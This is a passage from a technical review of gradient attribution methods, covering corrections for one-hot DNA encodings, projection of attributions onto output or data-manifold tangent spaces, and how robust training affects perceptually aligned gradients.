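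Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on real data from ten experiments that record where particular proteins bind to DNA. The true maps were unknown, so they used the average map of 50 networks as the reference. The correction brought individual maps closer to this average where the angles were large. Random normal components mostly cancel in such an average, so the result is mainly evidence that these components differ between networks.

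Majdandzic and colleagues also looked at networks that predict the activity of enhancers (DNA that boosts the activity of genes), the accessibility of DNA in 161 cell types, and the strength of accessibility signals along a sequence. The corrected maps showed known motifs more cleanly. However, the researchers chose the published examples from these networks for their large angles and convincing gains in clarity, so the examples show that the correction can help but not how often it does.

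They note that many positions with large angles have low scores, so correcting them makes little visible difference. The largest changes occur where all four entries have the same sign, and the correction doesn't remove noise from other sources. They still recommend always applying it, since they rarely saw it make a map look worse.

The correction also doesn't change where a method computes its gradients. In these tests, SmoothGrad added noise to the inputs, and Integrated Gradients started from a baseline of all zeros, where the numbers at each position sum to 0 instead of 1. At points off the plane, even the tangential component can reflect arbitrary behaviour. For example, let s be the sum of the four inputs at a position that contains an A. The functions x_A and s²x_A agree everywhere on the plane, where s = 1. But s rises from 0 to 1 along the path from the baseline, so the corrected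 Integrated Gradients score for the second function is a third of the score for the first.

### In silico mutagenesis

In silico mutagenesis is slower but does not use gradients. It replaces each letter in turn with each of the other three, runs the network on every altered sequence, and records how much the output changes. All these inputs are properly coded sequences, so the network's behaviour off the plane cannot affect the results, and there is no normal component to correct. The method takes three runs per position, or 600 for a sequence of 200 letters.

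Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, derived the mean subtraction from the effects of mutations. To first order, replacing letter a with letter b changes the output by G_b − G_a. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (2023) uses the same formula for RNA. The score for the letter present is its own effect, which is zero, minus the average effect over all four letters. For the A in the table this gives 0 − (0 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.3, and in general it gives G_a − μ. The corrected score therefore estimates how far the output would fall, on average, if the letter were replaced with one drawn at random from all four. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* (2026) also centres its mutagenesis scores on the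 four-letter mean.

Sasse and colleagues compared the corrected gradient's estimates with full mutagenesis on 9,158 stretches of DNA in 81 cell types. The average correlation was 0.7, consistently higher than for the raw gradient. The improvement was smaller when they compared only the scores of the letters present. For comparison, mutagenesis profiles from two training runs of the same network correlated at only 0.58. For sequences of 20,000 letters, the gradient method was about 8,000 times faster than full mutagenesis.

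Part of the remaining gap has to do with the shape of the data. One-hot sequences are isolated points, at the corners of the region where the four numbers for each position are non-negative and sum to 1. Majdandzic and colleagues treat the points between the corners as letter probabilities, but the network never trains on them. The proof that models with equal outputs have equal projected gradients requires a continuous manifold, so it does not apply here. For example, the functions x_A and x_A² agree on every sequence, because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, but where the letter is A, their gradients are 1 and 2 in the A entry. Based on the second gradient, replacing A should lower the output by 2, but the output actually falls by 1, and projection does not correct this error.

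Sasse and colleagues found signs of such curvature. The correlation with full mutagenesis reached 0.85 after seven passes through the training data and fell to 0.71 after eleven, when the network's predictions were best. They suspect that the network first learned simple additive effects and then interactions that a gradient cannot represent.

*Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* (2024) uses Integrated Gradients but feeds the network only one-hot sequences. The integration path runs through probability distributions over letters, and at each step the method samples complete sequences from the current distribution. A softmax turns four parameters into the probabilities at each position. Adding the same constant to all four doesn't change the probabilities, so the gradient with respect to the parameters already sums to zero.

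### Zero-sum and wild-type scores

*Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) places the correction in a wider theory. It uses "gauge freedom", a term from physics, for a change in a model's parameters that leaves all its predictions the same. Many attribution maps amount to an additive model, which predicts the output near one sequence as a constant plus a value for each letter. Adding any amount to all four values at a position and subtracting it from the constant leaves the predictions unchanged. *GaugeFixer*, a software package for removing such freedoms, illustrates this with a one-position sequence and a two-letter alphabet. If the outputs are 0 for A and 2 for B, the constant can be 0 with letter values of 0 and 2, or 1 with letter values of −1 and 1.

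The second choice is the zero-sum gauge, which mean subtraction produces. Researchers used it long before they applied it to neural networks. *Beyond position weight matrices* (2013) derived it in a model of protein binding as the choice that minimizes the sum of the squared letter values.

Posfai and colleagues also describe the wild-type gauge, which sets the value of each letter in a reference sequence to zero. In the example it gives (0, −0.4, −0.3, −0.5). This removes the arbitrary constant and implies the same effect for each swap as the corrected gradient, but the entries sum to −1.2, so the vector is not tangent to the plane. The wild-type gauge is more convenient for a geneticist who wants to know what each mutation would do. The corrected gradient is better for showing which of the existing letters matter, since the wild-type gauge scores them all zero.

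### Outputs of unit length

Exact constraints can also apply to a model's output. A network that estimates where a person is looking produces a vector of three numbers, and a fixed final step, which Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) call a decoder in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, divides the vector by its length to give a direction. Doubling all three numbers doesn't change the predicted direction, but an attribution method that explains the raw numbers will credit any pixel that makes them larger.

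The curved surface is now a sphere in the space of outputs, and the projection acts on the output change that each input causes, not on the attribution vector. In two dimensions, suppose the network produces z = (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction p = (0.6, 0.8). Brightening one pixel changes z by (0.6, 0.8) per unit, which lengthens z without turning it. Brightening another changes z by (−0.8, 0.6) per unit, which turns it by a fifth of a radian. A common method attributes the sum of the raw coordinates to the pixels, which gives the first pixel 1.4 and the second −0.2. Projecting the changes onto the circle's tangent at p reduces the first pixel's change to zero and keeps the second's in full.

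The derivative of the decoder z/‖z‖ is

(I − ppᵀ)/‖z‖

where I is the identity matrix. This is the projection onto the tangent space of the sphere, divided by the length of z. The decoder ignores exactly the multiples of p, which make up the normal space of the sphere at p.

Other decoders can discard changes in directions that are not normal. For example, a model can predict a rotation by producing two three-dimensional vectors and applying the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which scales the first vector to unit length, removes from the second any part that lies along the first, and scales the remainder. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the second changes to (0.1, 1, 0). Gram–Schmidt removes the 0.1, so the predicted rotation does not change. But the change in the vectors has a component tangent to the surface formed by pairs of perpendicular unit vectors. This component is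 a rotation of 0.05 radians, so an orthogonal projection would incorrectly give a turn of about 3 degrees. Bin Zaqy and Bent therefore use the derivative of the decoder itself, which gives the correct answer of zero.

They also tested unit quaternions, which describe a rotation by four numbers whose squares sum to 1. These lie on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and the ignored direction is again normal to it. In artificial images, the left half determined the rotation and the right half determined only the length of the output. Separate parts of the network processed the two halves, so the right half could not affect the predicted rotation. When attributions were based on the size of the raw gradient, about a quarter of the total still fell on the right half. With projection, at most 0.02 per cent did, as expected by construction. In similar tests with angles and directions, the difference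 almost vanished for two of the three attribution methods when a single network processed the whole image.

With photographs of objects, the quaternion network normalised its own output, so projection had no sensitivity to length to remove. The tangent method still did better than the coordinate sum with Grad-CAM, which builds a map from a network's internal features. When Bin Zaqy and Bent deleted the pixels each method ranked highest, the predicted rotation moved by an average of 56.6 degrees for the tangent method and 47.8 for the sum. They attribute the gain to a single sum missing some rotations. At the quaternion (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), for example, the sum is at its maximum, so no small rotation changes it to first order. The advantage was not statistically significant with a larger network, and with LayerCAM, a different way of building the map, the coordinate sum did better than the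 plain tangent map.

Their Gram–Schmidt network allowed a cleaner comparison. Deleting pixels moved the prediction by 48.9 degrees when the attributions were computed for the sum of the raw outputs, and by 49.2 degrees when they were computed for the sum of the entries of the decoded rotation matrix. The second sum is unaffected by anything the decoder discards, but it did about as well as the first. Only the full derivative, which keeps all three directions of rotation, reached 63.0 degrees. Removing the discarded directions guarantees that an attribution assigns no credit to changes that cannot affect the prediction, but it does not make the attribution good at finding the pixels that matter most.

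### Why DNA is the strongest case for projection

The loan applicant whose taxes did not match his income needed the normal component of classifier B's gradient. A geneticist never needs it for a DNA sequence, because the four numbers at each position always sum to 1, even in a rare mutation, a gene from another species or a sequence designed to fool the network. A network can respond strongly when all four inputs rise together, but no sequence makes them do so, and reporting that response would not help anyone predict the network's output for any sequence. The case for projection is therefore stronger here than for any constraint that researchers infer from data.

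This holds only if the software follows the encoding rule for every letter. Sequencing machines record letters they cannot identify as N. Some programs code N as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which still sums to 1. For the A in the table, the gradient then predicts that changing A to N lowers the output by 0.3, which is the corrected score. Other programs code N as four zeros, which takes the input off the plane, and the predicted fall is then 0.9, the raw score. Explaining how such a model handles unreadable letters therefore requires the mean that the correction subtracts.

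## Digits and medical images, where an autoencoder estimates the tangent space

No encoding rule separates realistic images from other arrays of pixels, so researchers have to learn an image manifold from examples. Bordt and colleagues used autoencoders to do this for handwritten characters, small photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. They wanted to know whether people find an attribution more meaningful when more of its length lies in the tangent space.

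Their claim changed between versions. In 2022 they said that an explanation had to lie in the tangent space as well as be related to the model. They did not count the normal component as an explanation, even if the model responded strongly to it. In 2023 they claimed that alignment with the tangent space makes attributions perceptually aligned.

Researchers can test the 2023 claim by showing people pictures. The 2022 claim is partly a decision about what to call an explanation, and no experiment on perception can settle it. That decision would exclude classifier B's weight on taxes from the explanation, although that weight lowered the score of the applicant who broke the tax rule.

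### Datasets made with autoencoders

Measuring a tangential fraction exactly requires knowing the tangent space, so Bordt and colleagues created a dataset whose tangent space they knew. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST, with codes of ten numbers. This kind of autoencoder learns codes that roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so decoding a random draw from that distribution produces a new image. They also trained a second network to recover the original labels from the codes and rebuilt images, and it was right for 96 per cent of the test images.

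They then drew new codes, decoded them into 32-by-32 images and labelled these with the second network. To remove unclear digits, they kept each image with a probability equal to the square of the labelling network's confidence, so an image labelled with 50 per cent confidence had a 25 per cent chance of being kept. They called the resulting dataset MNIST32. They trained the classifier they wanted to explain, a small convolutional network, only on these generated digits, and it reached a test accuracy above 99 per cent.

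Every image in MNIST32 is the decoder's output for a known code, so the ten columns of the decoder's Jacobian at that code span the tangent space at the image. Anders and colleagues had kept only the directions with the largest singular values, but Bordt and colleagues used all the columns, so even a code entry that barely changes the image counts as a full tangent direction.

This generative approach works poorly for more varied images. Short codes produce unconvincing samples, and the best generators of this type need codes nearly as long as the image. If k equals d, every vector is tangent and the fraction is always 1. For CIFAR10, the medical images and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), Bordt and colleagues used a reconstructive approach instead. They passed each real image through an autoencoder and trained the classifier on the reconstruction, with the original label.

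The reconstructions lie on the surface that the decoder can produce, but real images may occupy only part of it. Some tangent directions computed from the Jacobian may therefore lead to images unlike any in the dataset. The reconstructions also lose detail. The autoencoder compresses each CIFAR10 image from 3,072 pixel values to 144 numbers, and the user study's instructions described the pictures as blurry.

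In both approaches, the classifier never trains on an original image. The tangent space therefore belongs to the same images that the classifier learned from, but the experiments don't test what critics of projection worry about most, which is that projection will delete the classifier's response to a feature the autoencoder missed. If the autoencoder smooths away a small lesion in the retina, the classifier cannot learn to use that lesion, so it has no response to delete. The experiments therefore don't show whether a hospital could safely project the explanations of a classifier trained on the original scans.

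### Fractions by method and dataset

Input × Gradient had the highest average tangential fraction of the four methods on MNIST32, at 0.40. The gradient averaged 0.31, and a random vector about 0.10. A fraction of 0.40 means that only 16 per cent of an attribution's squared length is tangential.

On all six datasets, the gradient was above the random level, and Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were above the gradient. The fractions lay between about 0.2 and 0.6 on EMNIST. The table gives the approximate range of the plotted fractions for the other five datasets, with the random level calculated from the sizes that Bordt and colleagues state.

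| Dataset | Pixel values (d) | Code entries (k) | Random level √(k/d) | Fractions plotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.8 |
| MNIST256 | 65,536 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Retinal photographs | 150,528 | 6,272 | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 57,344 | 7,168 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.4 |

For the chest X-rays, Bordt and colleagues give a random level of 0.20 instead of 0.35. If 0.35 is right, most of the plotted range is below chance. The lower figure would be correct if the classifier received each greyscale image copied into three colour channels, which is plausible because they started from a network pre-trained on colour photographs. The ranking of the methods is the same either way, since they projected every attribution onto the same tangent space.

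MNIST256 contains the same kind of generated digits, enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels by an extra layer at the end of the decoder. This adds 64,512 directions in which the data never vary and leaves the manifold's dimension unchanged, so the random level falls by a factor of eight. The measured fractions stayed well above that level but were all below about 0.3, so the same sort of digit can have a much lower fraction at a higher resolution. Some of the drop may be due to the classifier, since Bordt and colleagues used a larger network for the enlarged digits.

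They also repeated the MNIST32 experiment ten times, each time with a new autoencoder, labelling network, dataset and classifier. The methods ranked in the same order in nine runs. In the other run, no method improved on the gradient.

Input × Gradient may have a higher tangential fraction for reasons that have little to do with the network. Multiplying the gradient by the image removes almost all of the attribution on a digit's black background, where the tangent vectors are also mostly small. Suppose a digit has 200 bright pixels, all of value 1, and its tangent vectors are zero everywhere else. If the gradient were pure noise, multiplying it by the image would leave a random vector in 200 dimensions, with a tangential fraction of about √(10/200), or 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the noise alone. Real tangent vectors extend a little beyond the stroke, so the gain would be smaller in practice,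 but the observed rise from 0.31 to 0.40 is also small. Multiplying random noise by the images would show how much of that rise comes from the images alone.

### Alignment during training

Before training, the gradient of the MNIST32 classifier is no closer to the tangent space than a random vector. The fraction of the gradient that lies in the tangent space rises quickly in the first steps of training, then falls as the network fits the labels more closely. Adversarial training avoids this fall and gives an average fraction of 0.68.

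Bordt and colleagues also trained a network on random labels, and its gradients still became somewhat aligned with the tangent space. They concluded that the network learns some properties of the manifold without help from the labels. This is probably partly because each training example changes the first-layer weights by a multiple of its own inputs, whatever its label, as in the loan classifiers. Here the inputs are pixels, and the input gradient is a combination of those weights, so it starts to resemble the images.

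A network that memorises random labels has no sensible rule for telling a 3 from an 8, so partial alignment is poor evidence that a network has learned the right features. The later fall in alignment suggests that what the network learns to fit the labels more closely makes its gradients less tangential.

### Why an ideal classifier might have a tangent gradient

There is also a theoretical argument for expecting alignment. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that one can treat a classifier's scores as an implicit model of how likely each image is within each class. Bordt and colleagues considered what happens if this implicit model is correct and the data scatter around a manifold. Let r be the distance from x to the closest manifold point Π(x), and assume that the density of images in class i is

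p(x | i) = h(r) · p_M(Π(x) | i)

where h describes how the density falls off away from the manifold and p_M is the density along it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The gradient of log h(r) is normal to the manifold and can be very large if the data lie close to it, but it is the same for every class. The other term stays constant along normal directions, so its gradient is tangent.

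Bordt and colleagues remove the shared term by dividing by the overall density p(x). If all classes are equally common, the logarithm of p(x | i)/p(x) is the log-probability of class i plus a constant. The gradients of an ideal classifier's log-probabilities would therefore lie in the tangent space, even though the gradients of its scores might not.

The argument requires h to be the same for every class. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that adds more noise. Noisier images lie further from the manifold, so distance from it is evidence of illness. The best possible classifier would use that evidence, and its gradient would have a normal component at any image slightly off the manifold. A doctor would want to know that the classifier relies on noise, because it might fail at a hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone.

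### A perfect classifier with normal gradients

Bordt and colleagues used an artificial dataset to prove that real classifiers can reach perfect accuracy without aligned gradients. In two dimensions, their manifold is the outline of a square with rounded corners, with x₁ running from −1/2 to 1/2 and x₂ from 0 to 1. Points with positive x₁ belong to one class and points with negative x₁ to the other, with a small gap between the classes.

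The classifier is a very wide two-layer ReLU network that separates the classes with the largest possible margin. Its output depends only on x₁, so its gradient is a multiple of (1, 0) at every data point. The top and bottom of the square run in that direction, so the gradient is tangent there (a fraction of 1). On the left and right sides it is normal (a fraction of 0). The classifier makes no errors, but its gradient is tangent for almost half the data and normal for almost half.

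In higher dimensions, the manifold is a closed curve that follows the edges of a box, and half its length runs in the x₁ direction. The theorem guarantees more than 49 per cent for each case, rather than 50, because the rounded corners and the gap take up a little of the curve. The proof uses earlier results that connect the training of infinitely wide networks with the largest-margin solution, so the effect does not require tampering with a network.

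The example also counts against the claim that alignment is necessary. Both the class and the classifier depend only on x₁, so (1, 0) is a good explanation everywhere on the square. On the left and right sides, projection reduces it to zero, just as projecting onto the separate segments for men and women removed gender from the loan explanation. Requiring a tangent attribution there would mean rejecting an accurate explanation of both the classifier and the data.

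This theorem does not show how often natural images behave this way. But Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) cite experiments in which the decision boundaries of trained classifiers ran so close to the data manifold that very small steps perpendicular to it could cross them.

### The user study

Bordt and colleagues asked 30 students, most with no experience of machine learning, to compare pairs of attribution maps. The students could choose either map or answer that the two were similar. The whole study took each student less than five minutes.

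| Maps compared | Question | Chose lower fraction | Chose higher fraction | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and tangential components, MNIST32 | Which is more structured? | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| Two attributions for the same digit, MNIST32 | Which is more structured? | 143 | 315 | 142 |
| Gradient and Input × Gradient, CIFAR10 | Which better highlights the object? | 36 | 217 | 47 |

The vote on components was almost unanimous, but the instructions made it easy by giving randomly placed red and blue dots as an example of an unstructured image and a letter A as an example of a structured one. The comparison of whole attributions is more informative because neither map was a projection. The average fractions were close, at 0.32 and 0.38, and the students chose the map with the higher fraction in just over half of all decisions.

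In the CIFAR10 comparison, the average fractions were 0.27 and 0.43. The students strongly preferred Input × Gradient, but this method partly copies the image into the map, which could help it highlight the object whatever the network does. The 300 decisions covered only 15 images, and each student made ten decisions. Bordt and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for all three comparisons. If their t-tests treated the decisions as independent, those p-values overstate the evidence that the results would hold for new images and people.

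None of the questions were about the network. The 2023 version reasonably reports the answers about structure as judgments of perceptual alignment. It also takes the CIFAR10 answers as evidence that aligned attributions are more explanatory, which does not follow. Suppose a network recognises ships by the water around them. A faithful attribution would highlight the water, so a student looking for the map that best highlights the ship would choose a different one.

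*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* tests whether explanations help people understand a model. In the study, 240 people tried to identify the attributes that mattered to a classifier. The images were synthetic, so the researchers could measure how relevant each attribute was and check the answers. People did worse with concept-based explanations than when they simply saw various images with the model's predictions. A similar test of tangential and normal components could show whether a clearer attribution map also gives people more accurate beliefs about the network.

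Bordt and colleagues also judged some medical maps themselves. They considered a SmoothGrad map of a chest X-ray better than the gradient because it concentrated on the region near the lungs, and they wrote that the gradient of a retinal classifier wrongly focused on the pupil. But an accurate classifier can rely on the wrong part of the image, and a map that highlights that part may then be correct. Their published code also blurs the highest-scoring pixels before laying the map over the image, which makes scattered scores look more like coherent regions.

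### How projection creates structure

Projected noise might have won nearly as many votes as the tangential components did. If the ten columns of the decoder's Jacobian J are independent, the tangential component of a gradient is

P∇f = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f

The product Jᵀ∇f contains ten numbers, the rates at which the network's score changes with each code entry. Each column of J is an image showing how the digit changes when one code entry changes, and the matrix (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between these columns. Every projected map is therefore a blend of the same ten digit-like patterns, and the network determines only the proportions.

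Suppose an image is a strip of six pixels, and every image in the dataset has a stroke on the two middle pixels that varies only in brightness. All tangent vectors are then multiples of (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). A network that uses only the third pixel has the gradient (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which projects to (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). An untrained network might have the gradient (0.7, −0.2, 0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1), which projects to (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0). Both projections show the stroke, and they are identical once scaled to the same length.

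A random tangent vector also looks structured, but it fails a standard test of whether an attribution depends on the network, so Bordt and colleagues do not consider alignment sufficient for an explanation. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (2023) describes the test, in which researchers randomise the parameters of one or more layers and require the attribution map to change substantially. A tangent vector drawn with a fixed random seed stays the same. A new seed would change the vector just as much whether or not the network was randomised, so the test also needs repeated runs on one network.

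Projection can make even a method that uses the network look less sensitive to it. Two unrelated random vectors typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions, but about 0.32 within a 10-dimensional tangent space. A trained and a randomised network could therefore have similar projected maps, as with the 30 shared patterns in Anders and colleagues' projections. In the 6,272-dimensional tangent space of the retinal photographs, the typical similarity would be only about 0.01, although the maps could still share the smoothness of the decoder's images.

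The noisy look of the normal component is also weak evidence. When the tangential component has a fraction of 0.31 of the gradient's length, the normal component has 95 per cent of it, so it looks much like the raw gradient, which people already knew to be noisy. Bordt and colleagues scaled both components to the same length before displaying them, which made the tangential one look about three times as strong relative to the normal one as it was.

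Normal vectors can also have structure. The letter A shown to the students as an example would probably lie mostly outside the tangent space of a handwritten 3, because no combination of the ten patterns for changing a 3 can reproduce it. Structure can also come from training noise. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) reports that random starting weights and the random choice of training batches affect image gradients, often by more than the signal. Some of this noise forms large-scale patterns that a viewer could mistake for a real difference between attributions. The tangential component could contain such noise too, and projection onto a digit manifold would make it look like part of a digit.

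The ten numbers in Jᵀ∇f are better evidence about the network than the picture is. For a small change δ in the code z,

f(D(z + δ)) − f(D(z)) ≈ (Jᵀ∇f)·δ

where D is the decoder. If one code entry controls the slant of a 7, its number predicts how the network's score for 7 will respond to a slightly more slanted digit. Anyone with the decoder can generate that digit and check the prediction, without having to judge whether the attribution map looks like a 7.

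## Robustly trained classifiers, whose gradients move toward the tangent space

A classifier can also be trained so that its gradient lies closer to the tangent space, and the gradient can then be shown without projection. Robust training, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, has this effect. It raised the average tangential fraction on MNIST32 from 0.31 to 0.68, and it also raised the fractions that Bordt and colleagues measured on CIFAR10, the chest X-rays and the retinal photographs.

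Researchers had already noticed that the gradients of robust classifiers tend to trace the object in the picture, and that repeatedly changing an image in the direction that raises the score for "dog" produces a rough picture of a dog. Gradients from ordinary classifiers mostly produce noise. Srinivas and colleagues tried to explain these perceptually aligned gradients by how robust models respond to off-manifold changes.

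### Why robust training shrinks the normal component

The best-known form of robust training is adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the change of limited size that most increases the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains on the changed image with the original label. Gradient-norm regularisation adds a penalty to the loss instead:

loss(f(x), y) + λ‖∇f(x)‖²

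where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The two methods are related. A change of length ε can lower a linear score by at most ε‖∇f‖, so training against the worst such change also favours a short gradient.

Neither method uses any information about the manifold, and both treat all directions alike. But the penalty splits into two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖P∇f‖² + λ‖∇f − P∇f‖²

A classifier needs some tangential gradient to give different images different scores, so shrinking that component too far increases its errors. It can shrink the normal component without increasing errors on real data, because that component doesn't affect the outputs there. Srinivas and colleagues offer this as an argument, not a proof, because it assumes that a network can adjust the two components independently.

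Training can move a linear model's gradient toward the tangent space. Suppose the bank trains a new linear model to reproduce classifier B's scores for real applicants, with a weak penalty on the squared length of the weights. B's own weights, (0.9, 4.1, −10), have a squared length of 117.6. The shortest weights that give the same scores are B's projected gradient, (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), with a squared length of 0.82, so the new model's weights end up close to these. For the man who paid 0.1 too much tax, this vector wrongly implied that B's score would rise by 0.003, when it actually fell by 1. The new model's score does rise by 0.003, so the vector that was misleading about B is a faithful explanation of the new model.

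### From tangential fractions to sensitivity

The equivalence that Srinivas and colleagues proved also gives numbers for models whose gradients are only partly tangent. To derive it, let g be the gradient at x, and let u be random noise whose entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and a small standard deviation σ. The noise changes the output by about g·u. When we square this and take the average, the products of different entries cancel, which leaves

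average of (g·u)² = σ²‖g‖²

Now keep only the normal part of the noise, u − Pu. Since P is an orthogonal projection, g·(u − Pu) equals (g − Pg)·u, and the same calculation gives σ²‖g − Pg‖². Dividing this by the first result gives the share of the squared output change that comes from normal directions:

‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖² = 1 − (tangential fraction)²

The last step uses Pythagoras' theorem, because Pg and g − Pg are perpendicular. The shares below are for MNIST32, which has 10 tangent and 1,014 normal directions.

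| | Random gradient | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangential fraction | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Share of squared sensitivity in normal directions | 99% | 90% | 54% |
| Squared sensitivity per tangent direction, as a multiple of that per normal direction | 1 | 11 | 87 |

The standard model is much more sensitive to a step along the manifold than to an equally long step in a typical normal direction, but normal directions still account for 90 per cent of its response to noise because there are a hundred times as many of them. These figures square the mean fraction for each model. The mean of the squared fractions would be larger, so the figures slightly overstate the normal share. If the fractions varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard model's normal share would be 88 per cent.

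### Three levels of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested sensitivity directly on CIFAR10. They trained networks with gradient-norm regularisation, noisy images or adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder with 128 code entries to estimate the tangent space at each image. They moved the image a fixed distance in a random tangential or normal direction and measured how much the output changed.

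All three methods followed the same pattern as the strength increased.

| Robustness | Response to normal steps | Response to tangential steps | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Larger than to tangential steps, but falling | Steady | High | Not perceptually aligned |
| "Bayes-aligned" | Smaller than to tangential steps | Steady | High | Most perceptually aligned |
| Excessive | Small | Falling | Falls steeply | Less aligned again |

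The middle level is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier possible with full knowledge of how the data arise. The fall in accuracy at the last level fits the argument that once the penalty has removed most of the normal gradient, more robustness has to come from reducing the tangential component. Alignment also rose with robustness on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. But when Srinivas and colleagues trained excessively robust networks on a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64 images, both accuracy and alignment declined.

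The standard CIFAR10 networks are more sensitive to a normal step than to a tangential one, unlike the standard MNIST32 model. To first order, the two responses are equal when the gradient's tangential fraction is √(128/3,072), or 0.20, the level for a random vector. The gradients of these CIFAR10 networks were therefore probably less tangential than random vectors, although Bordt and colleagues measured an average of 0.27 on CIFAR10, against a random level of 0.22. The difference may arise because Bordt and colleagues trained on reconstructed images. A network trained on the original photographs can also use fine detail that the reconstructions lack, and its response to that detail counts as normal.

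Srinivas and colleagues measured perceptual alignment indirectly, without human judges. They compared each gradient with an estimate of ∇ log p(x | y), the direction in which an image becomes more probable for its class. They took the estimate from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and used another network to score how similar the two pictures looked. The results show that gradients from moderately robust networks look more like the output of a good image generator, which is a weaker finding than showing that they match the gradients of the best possible classifier.

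The middle level can also be hard to reach without losing accuracy. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent on CIFAR10, and from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps for CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST from 1 to 5. The clearer maps from adversarially trained models raised agreement with the statement "I trust the model's classification" from 2.02 to 3.08, although these models made about twice as many errors as standard ones on both datasets. On a pixel-removal test of faithfulness, the plain gradient's score changed by at most 0.03.

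### The signal manifold

A tangent gradient can still highlight the wrong part of an image. A photograph of a dog on a lawn would still be realistic if the grass were a little longer, so some tangent directions change only the lawn. If cats and dogs appear on the same lawns, those changes don't help a classifier tell cats from dogs. Bordt and colleagues conceded in 2022 that the tangent space is a poor guide to importance when images contain irrelevant objects.

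Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a distractor, the remaining pixels, whose distribution is the same for every class. The signal manifold is the data manifold with the distractor masked out. They hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.

They argue that the gradients of the best possible classifier do lie there. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class i is

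∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

At the distractor pixels, ∇ log p(x | j) is assumed to be the same for every class j. The probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, so the sum equals the first term and cancels it, making the gradient at those pixels zero.

However, this step needs a stronger assumption than their definition of a distractor. The cancellation requires that the distractor carry no information about the class even when the signal is known. Suppose a classifier must tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and the wall behind them has the same range of colours in both classes. The wall is a distractor by their definition, but it also shows how yellow the light is. The best classifier would use that to correct the tomato's apparent colour, so its gradient on the wall would not be zero.

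Some datasets have no useful division between signal and the rest of the image. In MNIST the whole digit is signal. In datasets with many varied classes, the background usually carries information about the class (a photograph of a fish probably contains water), so it is signal too. Srinivas and colleagues note that even the best possible classifier's gradient would not single out the object in such a dataset.

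To test the hypothesis, they placed a fixed letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to only the digit or only the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive still. This supports the idea that robust networks ignore distractors, but it cannot show whether the signal manifold or the data manifold matters. The letter has the same shape in every image, so distorting it moves the image off both manifolds. A letter that varied in slant would separate them, because a small change of slant would keep the image on the data manifold but move it off the signal manifold.

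### Gradients that highlight where a digit could have been

The BlockMNIST dataset from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) inspired the test with the letter. Each BlockMNIST image stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square pattern in random order. Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. The gradients of the standard networks nevertheless highlighted both halves of the image, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

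Shah and colleagues suspected that a standard network's gradient for one image also highlights places where digits appear in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. On this version, the standard networks' gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the square.

They also proved that leakage occurs in a simpler dataset. In the simplest version, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. A very wide two-layer network with the largest possible margin between the classes can have a gradient that is equally large at all five possible signal positions and zero at the last five.

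The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ behaves the same way. For the input with x₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, its gradient is 1 at all five positions, although only x₁ carries information about this example. The other four entries are faithful in the sense of reliance anywhere, since raising x₂, for example, would raise the output. They are misleading only to someone who wants to know which variable determined this particular output.

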